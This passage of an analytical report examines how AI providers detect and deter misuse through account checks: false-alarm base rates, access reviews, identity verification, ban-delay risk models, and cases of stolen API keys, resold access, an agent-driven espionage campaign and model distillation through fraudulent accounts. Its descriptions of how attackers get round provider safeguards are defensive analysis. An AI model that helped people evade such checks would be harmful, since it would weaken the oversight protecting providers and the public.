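After installation, the system will refuse some requests that it should approve, so the weights and thresholds need adjusting. A wrongly refused employee can complain to a manager who knows what the job requires, but an AI provider with millions of customers seldom has such a person to ask. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a practical guide prepared with 24 collaborators, describes example systems that organisations can adopt voluntarily.

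### Why most alarms are false

When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector will flag mostly legitimate users. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for systems that detect network break-ins, and the reasoning also applies to accounts.

Suppose 100 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts are malicious. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 90 malicious accounts and about 1,000 legitimate ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts are malicious.

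The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence. If b is the share of all accounts that are malicious, d the share of malicious accounts that the detector catches, and f the share of legitimate accounts that it flags, then the chance that a flagged account is malicious is

(b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Better detection barely changes the result, while fewer false alarms change it a great deal.

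| Detector | Malicious accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Share that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Catches every malicious account | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Raises a tenth as many false alarms | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Axelsson's example was a small network that recorded a million events a day, of which about 20 came from break-ins. For about two-thirds of its alarms to be correct, even a detector that caught every break-in could wrongly flag only one harmless event in 100,000. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, only 2% of alarms would be correct. Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times the level needed.

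In the Telenor data, challenging one login in six would have caught 68 of the 87 known takeovers. That would have required about two million challenges, or about 30,000 for each takeover caught.

Axelsson cites studies of industrial plants suggesting that most operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. In the example of 1,090 flagged accounts, a reviewer would find about eleven legitimate accounts for every malicious one, and might start to dismiss the flags without looking closely. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly, but that a detector is useless if everyone ignores it. The paper proposes rules based on waiting times as a compromise.

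An alarm can justify a mild response even if it is usually wrong. An 8% chance of misuse is above the earlier 1% threshold for withholding a working exploit but below the 20% threshold for withholding a list of common coding mistakes, so the provider could deny exploits to all 1,090 accounts and still give them the list. Closing the accounts would punish about 1,000 legitimate customers to remove 90 malicious ones.

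### What a second check changes

Suppose the provider gives the flagged accounts a second check that catches 90% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones. The second check flags 81 of the 90 malicious accounts and 50 of the 1,000 legitimate ones, so the malicious share of flagged accounts rises from 8% to 62%. However, the provider now misses 19 of the original 100 malicious accounts, compared with 10 after the first check.

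The second check is useful here because the first has already cleared nearly everyone. If the provider ran the second check on all 1,000,000 accounts, it would wrongly flag about 50,000.

The calculation also assumes that the second check uses different evidence from the first. If both checks flag the same security vocabulary, a legitimate researcher who fails the first will probably fail the second. If half of the 1,000 legitimate accounts failed again, only 14% of the accounts that failed both checks would be malicious.

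For logins, a good second check is available. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts and 1.2 million challenges to users presumed legitimate. A prompt on the owner's phone stopped 99% of hijackers who had obtained the password through phishing and 90% of those targeting a particular person. A code sent by text message stopped 96% of the first group and 76% of the second. Asking where the owner had last logged in stopped only 10% of phishers, because they could trick the owner into telling them.

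Owners often failed these challenges too. Only 35% passed a phone prompt when logging in from a familiar device or network, partly because many gave up or looked for another method. But more than 97% of challenged users got into their account within a short time. If the 1,090 flagged cases were logins by 90 phishers and 1,000 owners, a phone prompt at these rates would let in about one phisher and, eventually, 970 owners. The high false positive rates of login scores are tolerable because most owners can correct the mistake themselves.

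### Missing labels for intent

A phone prompt stops a thief who does not have the owner's phone, but an owner who plans to misuse the account will pass it. If the 90 malicious accounts in the example all belonged to such owners, a phone prompt would leave the malicious share at about 8%. An AI provider can use login checks to find stolen accounts, but it needs other evidence to judge what the rightful owner intends.

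That evidence is hard to turn into a score. To set a score's weights and measure its errors, a provider needs labels, which are past cases where someone has established the right answer. The owner of a stolen account can often supply that answer by reporting that the login was not theirs. LinkedIn's labels came from staff who investigated such reports. At the same 10% false positive rate, Freeman's score caught 75% of attacks with equal weights for every feature and 89% with weights learned from labelled cases.

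Stolen passwords gave Google another source of labels. Doerfler and colleagues compared login records with separate collections of these passwords, then grouped the logins that appeared to come from the same attacker. They examined 100 of the suspected phishing logins by hand, and all 100 were hijackings.

Even login labels are incomplete. Apart from those in the botnet incident, LinkedIn did not know which of the logins it had blocked were real attacks. Freeman and colleagues believed that most of these uncertain cases were not account takeovers, so they excluded them.

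The gaps are much larger for misuse. An owner has good reason to report a stolen account, but an attacker who is asked about a suspicious request will give the same answer as a defender. If the provider grants the request, any harm may happen weeks later on a stranger's computer, with nothing to connect it to the conversation. If the provider refuses, there is no outcome to label. Investigations do sometimes trace an attack back to an account, but these cases may mostly involve careless attackers, and a score trained on such cases could miss careful attackers.

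A provider could use substitutes, such as its own past bans or the flags from its monitors. The score would then predict which accounts the monitors flag, including any defenders they flag by mistake, as happened to some developers in early 2026. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues found a similar problem when they used Telenor's failed logins as a substitute for confirmed attacks. When they raised the risk score for browsers and addresses that were common in failed logins, the system became worse at telling attackers from owners. They think this happened because attackers chose popular browsers that many owners also used.

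Without labels, a provider also cannot tell how often its flags are right. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000,000 accounts were malicious, instead of 100. The number of flagged accounts would fall only from 1,090 to 1,009, but the share of them that were malicious would fall from 8% to 0.9%. To tell the two cases apart, the provider would have to investigate a sample of the flagged accounts, and many of those investigations could fail to establish what the owner intended.

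## Access reviews, account bans and identity checks for language models, 2020 to 2025

A company that has no record of a sender can still ask what the sender plans to do. When OpenAI opened its large language model GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, it at first admitted only customers and uses it had approved. Developers joined a waiting list, and those admitted used GPT-3 through an API, an interface that sent their text to the model on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI provided access this way partly to limit misuse, since it could cut off a harmful customer but could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

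Before an app built on GPT-3 could go live, its developer also had to pass a production review. The review covered whether OpenAI already supported that kind of use, how open-ended and risky the app was, how the developer would deal with misuse, and who the end users were. OpenAI worried most about open-ended apps, because a tool that writes any amount of text on any subject is easy to use for spam. According to Packt's *Going live*, part of a handbook on GPT-3, an app counted as live once it served more than five people, even if they were all colleagues. A developer who skipped the review could lose access without warning. OpenAI's review form gave an expected response time of about two business days.

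The review covered a developer's plans, but OpenAI could not check by hand whether the app followed them. By March 2021, more than 300 apps were using GPT‑3, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Reading all of that would have taken about 37,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

In November 2021, OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list for developers in supported countries, crediting models that followed instructions better, a free content filter and its own monitoring. It kept the production review until March 2023, when it said in *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* that better automated monitoring had made the review unnecessary. A spokesperson said that the overwhelming majority of apps had passed, so the review turned away few applicants, though it may have discouraged some bad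 ones from applying.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, and had capped the length of answers to make fake articles harder to produce. But much of the misuse it found was of other kinds, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. In a pilot study, the length caps had little effect on violations.

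### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) turned OpenAI's arrangement into a general argument, arguing that a developer who publishes a model gives everyone the same file and cannot limit it to good purposes. Microsoft researchers had tried a middle way with DialoGPT, a chatbot. Because its replies were often offensive, they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not use the model without that code, but those who found a substitute online could use it without restriction.

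Under structured access, people use the model without possessing it. The developer needs use controls, which determine who may use the model and for what, and modification controls, which stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy without them. Use controls can be part of the model or part of the procedure for getting access. To keep a model from diagnosing patients, for example, a developer could remove medical text from its training data or turn away customers who want it for diagnosis. The second method lets the developer give customers different levels of access and change the rules later. Account-level checks depend on structured access, since nobody can suspend an account for a model that runs on the user's own machine.

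Shevlane considers the objection that this gives AI companies too much power. He replies that publishing a model lets people use it as they like but gives them no say in how others use it, and that those who already have money, data or legal authority may gain the most. Governments or independent bodies, rather than the companies, could set the rules for access. The reply works only if they do, because otherwise a company that profits from selling access also decides who is trustworthy enough to buy it.

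### Usage tiers

After OpenAI ended its reviews, new API accounts still started with low limits. The company sorts API customers into usage tiers, which set how many requests an account may send and sometimes which models it may use. An account moves up as it gets older and its total payments increase. In 2025, the top tier required an account to have paid $1,000 in total and made its first payment at least 30 days earlier.

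A banned customer who returns under a new name must wait 30 days to get back to the top tier, which works like the probation that Friedman and Resnick described for newcomers. The payments are a weaker deterrent than they seem because they buy model use, so an attacker who already wanted $1,000 worth of answers loses only the time.

A payment record shows that someone has a working means of payment and has kept the account for a while, but not what the account has asked for. A fraud ring that generates a million messages will reach the top tier sooner than a student who asks ten questions a week, so a provider that used the tier as a trust score would rank the fraud ring above the student.

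### Know-your-customer checks

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to find out who a client is, who really owns the client's business, and whether its transactions fit its stated purpose. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out the chips used to train AI models.

The duties would apply only to customers who bought more than a set number of calculations in total. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train GPT-4, a later OpenAI model whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Few customers would reach it, and those who did could afford the paperwork. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and identity details for anyone who owned at least a quarter of the business or effectively controlled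 it. It would ask what the computing was for and watch for use that did not match the stated purpose. It would report some customers to the government, such as those with unclear funding or links to a country of concern. Since providers already bill by the hour for each chip, they could measure use without reading a customer's data.

When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers evaded the rule by splitting their transactions into smaller ones or hiding behind shell companies. An AI developer could likewise divide a large training run among several providers. To detect this, the providers would have to compare customer lists, which US competition law may restrict. Banks also largely ignored the reporting duty for over a decade, until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985.

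In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify customers' identities. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unenacted in March 2025. In November 2026, BIS (2026) issued a different rule on remote use of advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for such chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement depends on where the customer or its parent company is based, regardless of the customer's conduct.

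Egan and Heim left out the use of finished models. Asking a chatbot for a working exploit takes far too little computing power to reach their threshold, so the company that runs the chatbot has to check who is asking.

### Identity and account history in 2025

OpenAI began to introduce identity checks for organisations in April 2025. In *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*, Gülen (2025) reported that organisations would need a government-issued ID to use some of the company's future models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) adds that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit slows down anyone opening many accounts, though one person with one passport could still verify four organisations a year if OpenAI did not block the ID.

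Passing the check did not guarantee access. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a customer says the company's identity contractor accepted their documents in August 2025, but OpenAI still refused access and offered no useful way to appeal. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had reasons it did not share. OpenAI has since replaced the single ID check. By mid-2026, its *API Organization Verification* listed business checks, identity checks or both, depending on what the customer wanted to use.

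In the same year, account records became part of the companies' formal arguments that their models were safe to release. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes these arguments, called safety cases, as structured and backed by evidence that a system is safe for a given use. The simplest safety case is that the model isn't capable enough to help anyone do serious harm. Once a model is that capable, the developer has to show that its safeguards prevent people who would misuse the model's abilities from getting access to them.

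In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections in its safety policy, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Classifiers blocked answers that could help with such weapons, and Anthropic could exempt vetted users whose legitimate work they would otherwise have blocked. OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August described similar safeguards for biology, including account enforcement, under which users who kept asking for dangerous help could lose their accounts. OpenAI also offered vetted life-science institutions a less restricted model.

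Both companies later extended these exceptions to cybersecurity, OpenAI through Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic through its verification programme. In 2025, OpenAI acted against accounts mainly by suspending or banning them. It has since added milder measures, such as GPT-6 Astra's stricter refusal boundary.

Enforcement depends on detecting misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes how classifiers checked requests and answers while other software summarised large numbers of conversations. Investigators used these tools to find patterns of misuse, including what the standard classifiers had missed, and ban the accounts responsible. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports similar work, including action against users, apparently in China, who seemed to be building a surveillance tool. Both reports cover only cases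 the companies found, so they cannot show what share of misuse ends in a ban.

### What a ban is worth

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify the protection that such measures give. They imagined a developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and asked how much risk would remain with the safeguards in place. They defined a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

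The models' developer suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests. If the requests continue, it warns the user and then bans the account. In the worst cases, a person reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make a replacement account hard to get. An earlier post, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, suggested using passports in the same way for a separate biology model.

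In the model, a ban works by delaying the attacker. To measure the delay, the developer hires a red team to try to get harmful answers from the protected system. Repeatedly banning the team would slow the test, so the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty to their score. A second team estimates the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods the team cannot use.

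The calculation then compares the world with and without the assistant. Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the average damage from a success, f(t) the share of attackers who give up after time t, and p(t) the chance of success for someone who spends that long. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) × f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers, from the impatient to the persistent. The developer works out R once with the success curve for attackers who have no AI assistant and once with the curve for the protected assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds. (The paper's printed formula for the first case uses the curve for an unprotected assistant, but its own definitions call for the curve without one.)

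The protected curve comes from the unprotected one. Suppose an attacker could make Q useful requests a month if nothing stood in the way, and that getting past the safeguards for r requests takes an extra time E(r). Then

p_protected(r / Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r / Q)

In other words, the attacker makes the same progress but takes longer over it, and more of them give up first.

An invented example shows how the time needed to replace banned accounts affects an attacker's chance of success. Each year 100 novices make an attempt. Fifty give up after one month, 30 after three and 20 after six, for a total of 260 months of effort. Each month of effort brings a 0.2% chance of success without AI and a 1% chance with an unprotected assistant. With safeguards on, extracting a month's worth of useful answers takes an extra half month of work and leads to three bans. If each new account takes 15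 days to get, the bans add another month and a half. The attacker then needs three months to make one month's progress, so the chance of success falls to about 0.33% per month.

| Situation | Bans per month of useful answers | Time to replace an account | Expected successes a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | – | 0.52 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0 | – | 2.60 | 2.08 |
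| Safeguards as described | 3 | 15 days | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Slower detection | 1 | 15 days | 1.30 | 0.78 |
| Easier new accounts | 3 | 1 day | 1.63 | 1.11 |

If monitors take longer to notice misuse, the attacker gets more answers from each account and suffers fewer bans, and the added risk more than doubles. If replacement accounts take one day to get instead of 15, the added risk triples, even though the monitors are as good as before. Bans then delay the attacker by only three days for each month of useful answers. The market in stolen and mass-produced accounts therefore matters a great deal to a provider that relies on bans.

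Detection time also matters if, after release, someone finds and shares a method that completely defeats the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues simulated this and found that, with their example settings, risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. They assume that the developer would fix the problem or restrict access within one month, which leaves a margin of two months.

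Real detection can take longer. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters*, spammers used one of OpenAI's models for four months before the company revoked their account, after outside researchers reported them. OpenAI probably watches for weapons work more closely than for spam, but a four-month delay would have used up the whole margin in the simulation.

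The UK AI Security Institute, some of whose researchers worked on the paper, describes the link between red-team results and a risk estimate as the paper's key contribution. That link rests on several assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some are false but that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. Two assumptions matter most for account bans. The first is that safeguards affect an attacker only by taking up time. An attacker with money but little patience can buy an account, so the developer has to convert the price into an equivalent delay in days, and the last two columns of the table depend heavily on that conversion. The second is that causing harm takes weeks or months of work with the assistant. If a few answers are enough, the attacker may finish before the first ban. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not handle such cases and call it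 a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

The model also excludes skilled and well-funded groups by definition, so a developer could show that novices gain little from its assistant and still have no estimate of how much a criminal gang or an intelligence service would gain.

### Credentials for dual-use answers

Clymer and colleagues use identity checks to enforce bans, while Wybitul would use them to decide who gets an answer. In his scheme, the provider and outside experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and set an access requirement for each. In his biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a certificate for handling dangerous pathogens. When the model starts to produce an answer in a restricted category, the system checks the user's credentials. It then gives the answer,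 refuses, or, if the classification is doubtful, answers and keeps a more detailed record.

Much of this could use existing services. Commercial identity checks cost less than $2 per user, and governments already certify some laboratories and staff. For classification, a provider could adapt its existing monitors. Wybitul also sketches a model that stores each kind of restricted knowledge in its own module. Anyone who kept a module from switching on to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge in it. Nobody had built or tested this design when he proposed it.

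*Asymmetry by Design* applied similar reasoning to cybersecurity a month later. Under its proposal, most users would get a model that blocks requests for exploits, while approved researchers, such as bug bounty participants, could make such requests under closer monitoring.

Wybitul acknowledges that the system links real names to sensitive questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. He also notes that some countries do not issue the certificates, so a provider would need another way to approve researchers there. Some dangerous knowledge may also consist entirely of parts that honest scientists need every day, in which case sorting knowledge into categories will not separate the dangerous from the ordinary.

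A more basic difficulty is his assumption that verification can deter nearly all attackers. A check is informative about intent only if it deters a larger share of attackers than of honest senders. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 senders, or 2%, are attackers, and that half of the honest senders complete verification. If only 5% of the attackers complete it, 10 attackers remain among 4,910 verified users, and the chance of misuse falls to 0.2%, below the 1% threshold for a working exploit in the earlier example. If half of the attackers complete it, the chance stays at 2%, and the provider gains an audit trail but no better estimate of intent.

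Nobody has measured that difference for AI services. It is probably large for a teenager experimenting at home and small for a trained scientist with a grievance, who already holds the certificate. Even a large difference is not enough for the most dangerous requests. With a threshold of 0.01%, one attacker among the 4,900 honest users would be too many. Access control therefore seems most useful for requests of moderate danger, where it can replace refusals that would mostly affect honest people. This is a narrower role than his title, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, suggests.

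### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work and that people had stepped in for a handful of decisions. The operators had posed as employees of a cybersecurity firm carrying out defensive tests.

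Real testers describe their work the same way as attackers who pose as testers. If nine in ten people in each group would say they had permission for a test, the statement doesn't change the provider's estimate of whether the sender is an attacker. The five questions in OpenAI's old production review had the same weakness, since applicants supplied the answers themselves.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying the organisations affected. The bans limited further damage but came after some of the intrusions. The operators were also much more skilled than the novices in Clymer's model. A state could set up a real company to pass an identity check, as money launderers have done with banks. Proof of permission from the owner of the target network would have been better evidence than anything the operators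 said about themselves, because the targets knew they had not ordered a test.

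## Stolen, resold and mass-produced accounts, 2024 to 2026

The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign lied about who they were. Other attackers steal accounts that a provider already trusts, buy access to stolen ones, or open thousands of new ones so that losing a few doesn't matter. The provider can then infer little about the person sending the requests from the name and history on file.

### Stolen keys

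Anyone who holds an API key can run the model at the owner's expense. Phone prompts don't protect a key, because a program uses it with nobody present to respond.

Sysdig, a cloud security company, named this kind of theft "LLMjacking". *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes a case the company observed, in which attackers took cloud credentials from a server with vulnerable software and used them to look for language models on the victim's cloud account. Their tools could test credentials on ten AI services. Sysdig also found traces of a program that lets many people share a pool of accounts without seeing the keys, which suggested the attackers meant to sell access.

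Brucato calculated that a thief who ran Claude 2 as fast as the cloud service allowed would have cost the account's owner about $8 a minute in one region, or $46,080 a day in four regions around the clock. This is a worst case based on prices and usage limits, not an actual bill. Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the worst case to more than $100,000 a day because newer models cost more.

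Sysdig also recorded about 85,000 requests that attackers sent using their access. On most days they sent a few hundred, but they sent 61,000 in three hours on 11 July 2024 and 15,000 on 24 July. Bursts that large are easy to spot against an account's history, while a few hundred requests a day could pass for ordinary growth.

About 95% of the content was role-play, much of it sexual. The market for stolen access included people a provider had banned and people in sanctioned countries. One user was a student in Russia working on a university project about a chatbot that shows students their timetables and grades. A message-level check would find nothing wrong with the student's requests, because the only problem was that they came from someone else's account.

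Under the beta formula, someone who steals an account with 40 good acts and no bad ones starts with a score of 0.976 instead of a newcomer's 0.50. If the thief then sends 40 harmful requests, the score falls to 0.50, and the owner faces restrictions as well as a bill. The owner may also struggle to prove what happened, because some attackers avoided accounts that stored prompts and answers, and others switched the storage off.

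### Resold access

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes a group that the company calls Storm-2139. Its members collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to enter AI services, including the one through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. They altered what the services would do and sold access with instructions. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

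In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the names of two more members of the group, in Florida and Illinois, to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases (Claims Journal, 2025). The court had already let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on, and some suspected members responded by writing to the company's lawyers to blame one another. The writer of one email mentioned a service with more than 3,500 users and possible thefts worth millions, but nobody has confirmed these figures and the writer may have been a rival.

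The lawsuit targeted the sellers, whom an account ban could not reach. Closing a stolen account mainly hurts the customer who owns it, while the seller switches to other credentials.

Resellers were still in business in November 2026, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency attributed attackers' lower costs largely to publicly available hacking software, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A provider can make resold access scarcer and more expensive, but it cannot stop an attacker from running an open model on their own computer, so better account checks may push some attackers from resellers to open models.

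Resale also mixes many people's behaviour into one record. Honest companies can use safety identifiers to tell their users apart, but an illegal reseller has a strong incentive to omit or invent them.

In the earlier example of 100 novices, the assistant added 0.35 expected successes a year when each banned account took 15 days to replace. If a reseller could replace accounts immediately, the assistant would add 1.21, and the only remaining delay would be the extra work of getting past the safeguards.

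### Copying models through fraudulent accounts

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

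| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | AI agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding agents and the use of tools |

The average is under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through services that resell it. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

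Anthropic connected the accounts through their IP addresses, the technical data attached to their requests, and the computer systems they used. The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods and sent matching patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic used the technical data to trace accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and it matched the data to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's public product plans. Anthropic caught that campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

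None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic has a stake in the argument, since it presented the campaigns as a reason to keep export controls on advanced chips. Whether or not distillation is theft, shared payment methods and synchronised traffic are signs of a common operator.

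In response, Anthropic built classifiers to detect patterns of distillation and tools to detect coordinated activity across many accounts. It began sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people had most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts. It was still developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training rival models.

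Other American companies reported similar copying. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had gone through outside routing services to hide where their requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically. Taipei Times (2026) took this as a sign that OpenAI's efforts to block distillation had not stopped it. In testimony prepared for the same committee in April, Mahmood listed Google and xAI among the companies that had accused Chinese firms of distillation, citing a report by Google's threat intelligence group.

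The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. That is about nine times the February total. On the busiest day, more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent produced nearly 3 million exchanges, or roughly 850 per account. That volume would stand out on a student's account but not on the account of a company with a busy help desk.

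The increase makes it hard to argue that Anthropic's February measures deterred copying. They may have helped Anthropic find more of it or stop it sooner, but the company hasn't published the figures needed to tell. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that one distillation campaign reached a model in Anthropic's strongest classes, Fable and Mythos. The other misuse cases it describes involved only weaker models.

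### Harm spread over several accounts

A reputation system keeps a history for each account, but one operation can use many accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for careful data analysis with the reasoning written out in full. Any analyst might send such a prompt, and the purpose becomes visible only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

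The same difficulty arises with more dangerous work. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes someone combining individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools into a harmful whole. The company therefore assesses cyber risk at the level of the operation or campaign. Before the release, OpenAI announced that it had also improved how its safeguards handle context from several conversations. That helps when someone splits up requests within one account, but if the steps come from separate accounts, OpenAI first has to discover that the accounts are connected.

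A calculation shows how much that discovery helps. Suppose an ordinary account sets off a monitor four times a month on average, with a typical random variation of about two. If an operation adds one flag a month to each of 100 accounts, their average rises to five, and no single account looks unusual. Together, though, 100 ordinary accounts should produce about 400 flags, with a typical variation of 20. The actual total of 500 is above the expected number by five times that variation, which would almost never happen by chance.

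The extra flags grow in proportion to the number of accounts, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. The method works best when nearly all the accounts in the group belong to the operation. If only 25 of the 100 did, the total would be about 425, which could easily be chance. This is one reason a reseller that mixes copying with ordinary traffic is hard to detect. The provider also has to use separate evidence, such as shared payments, to form the group. If it searched through millions of possible groups for a high total, it would find some by chance.

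OpenAI's threat model also covers compromised trusted identities (approved accounts that someone else has taken over) and approved users who go beyond the work they were cleared for. A few stolen accounts can raise the average risk of an entire access tier. In the first example, the chance of misuse was 0.1% per request for verified firms. If thieves control one in 100 verified accounts, half of the requests from those stolen accounts are harmful, and all accounts send the same number of requests, the average rises to 0.6%. At one in 50, it reaches 1.1%, and the tier as a whole no longer meets the 1% threshold for a working exploit.

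### Linking accounts and its mistakes

Linking accounts is the only common defence that deals directly with an operation split across accounts. Anthropic's cases show that linking can work, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the share of coordinated accounts it misses or the number of unrelated customers it links by mistake.

Mistakes are likely because there are so many pairs of accounts to compare. A provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs. If one in every 100,000 pairs of unrelated accounts appeared to share a payment method, the provider would find 5 million false links. Suppose it also required the accounts to be active at the same times, and one in 10,000 unrelated pairs met that condition by chance. If the two coincidences were independent, only 500 false links would remain.

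Honest users' accounts often aren't independent. Colleagues at a small company may pay with the same card, work the same hours from the same office, and send similar requests because they are building the same product. Students on a course may do much the same. So the signals that identify a fraud ring also identify honest groups, and a provider that bans every linked account could cut off a whole company because of one member.

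A link between accounts is a better reason to review them than to ban them. A reviewer can ask the company who its users are, which a front company will find harder to answer than a real one. Another drawback of device and behaviour records is that the provider has to collect and keep them for everyone to find the few accounts that match. The provider has less behaviour to compare for customers with zero data retention, but it still has their payment details and account records.

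Stricter checks when an account opens can reduce the number of accounts that need linking later. Anthropic's tighter verification applies to special programmes for students, researchers and start-ups, who are less likely than large companies to have the expected paperwork. These programmes had already attracted fraud, so a provider that wants to keep them open may have little choice but to tighten its checks.

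### Protecting keys and logins

A short-lived key limits how long a thief can use it. At Brucato's worst-case rate of $1,920 an hour, a stolen key that expires after an hour can cost its owner at most $1,920. A key that lasts 90 days could cost $4.1 million if nobody noticed, though most owners would. Short-lived keys add complexity for honest customers, whose programs must keep obtaining new ones and whose products stop working if a renewal fails. The keys also do little against an intruder who controls the server that requests them. Sysdig's recommendations therefore include updating software, storing credentials safely, and giving each account only the permissions it needs.

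Hardware security keys, small devices plugged in or tapped at login, have the strongest published results. Google reported in 2019 that none of the users who relied only on such keys fell victim to targeted phishing in its study. Phone prompts and text-message codes stopped only some of these attacks. A hardware key works only with the website where its owner registered it, so a fake login page gets nothing useful from it.

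One-time codes don't have this protection. Fadilpašić (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude imitated in fake ads that steal credentials*, reported on advertisements that used the names of AI products to collect passwords and these codes. The criminals wanted advertisers' accounts, but the same trick could work on a user of an AI model.

Users have to buy, carry and replace hardware keys, and an owner who loses their only key may lose the account. OpenAI requires stronger login security for individual users of Daybreak Blue but not for the general public. Placing the burden on those users seems sensible, since a verified account is worth more to a thief. Hardware keys protect a person's login, but they don't protect an API key copied from a server or stop an account holder from selling access.

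### Location limits and shared warnings

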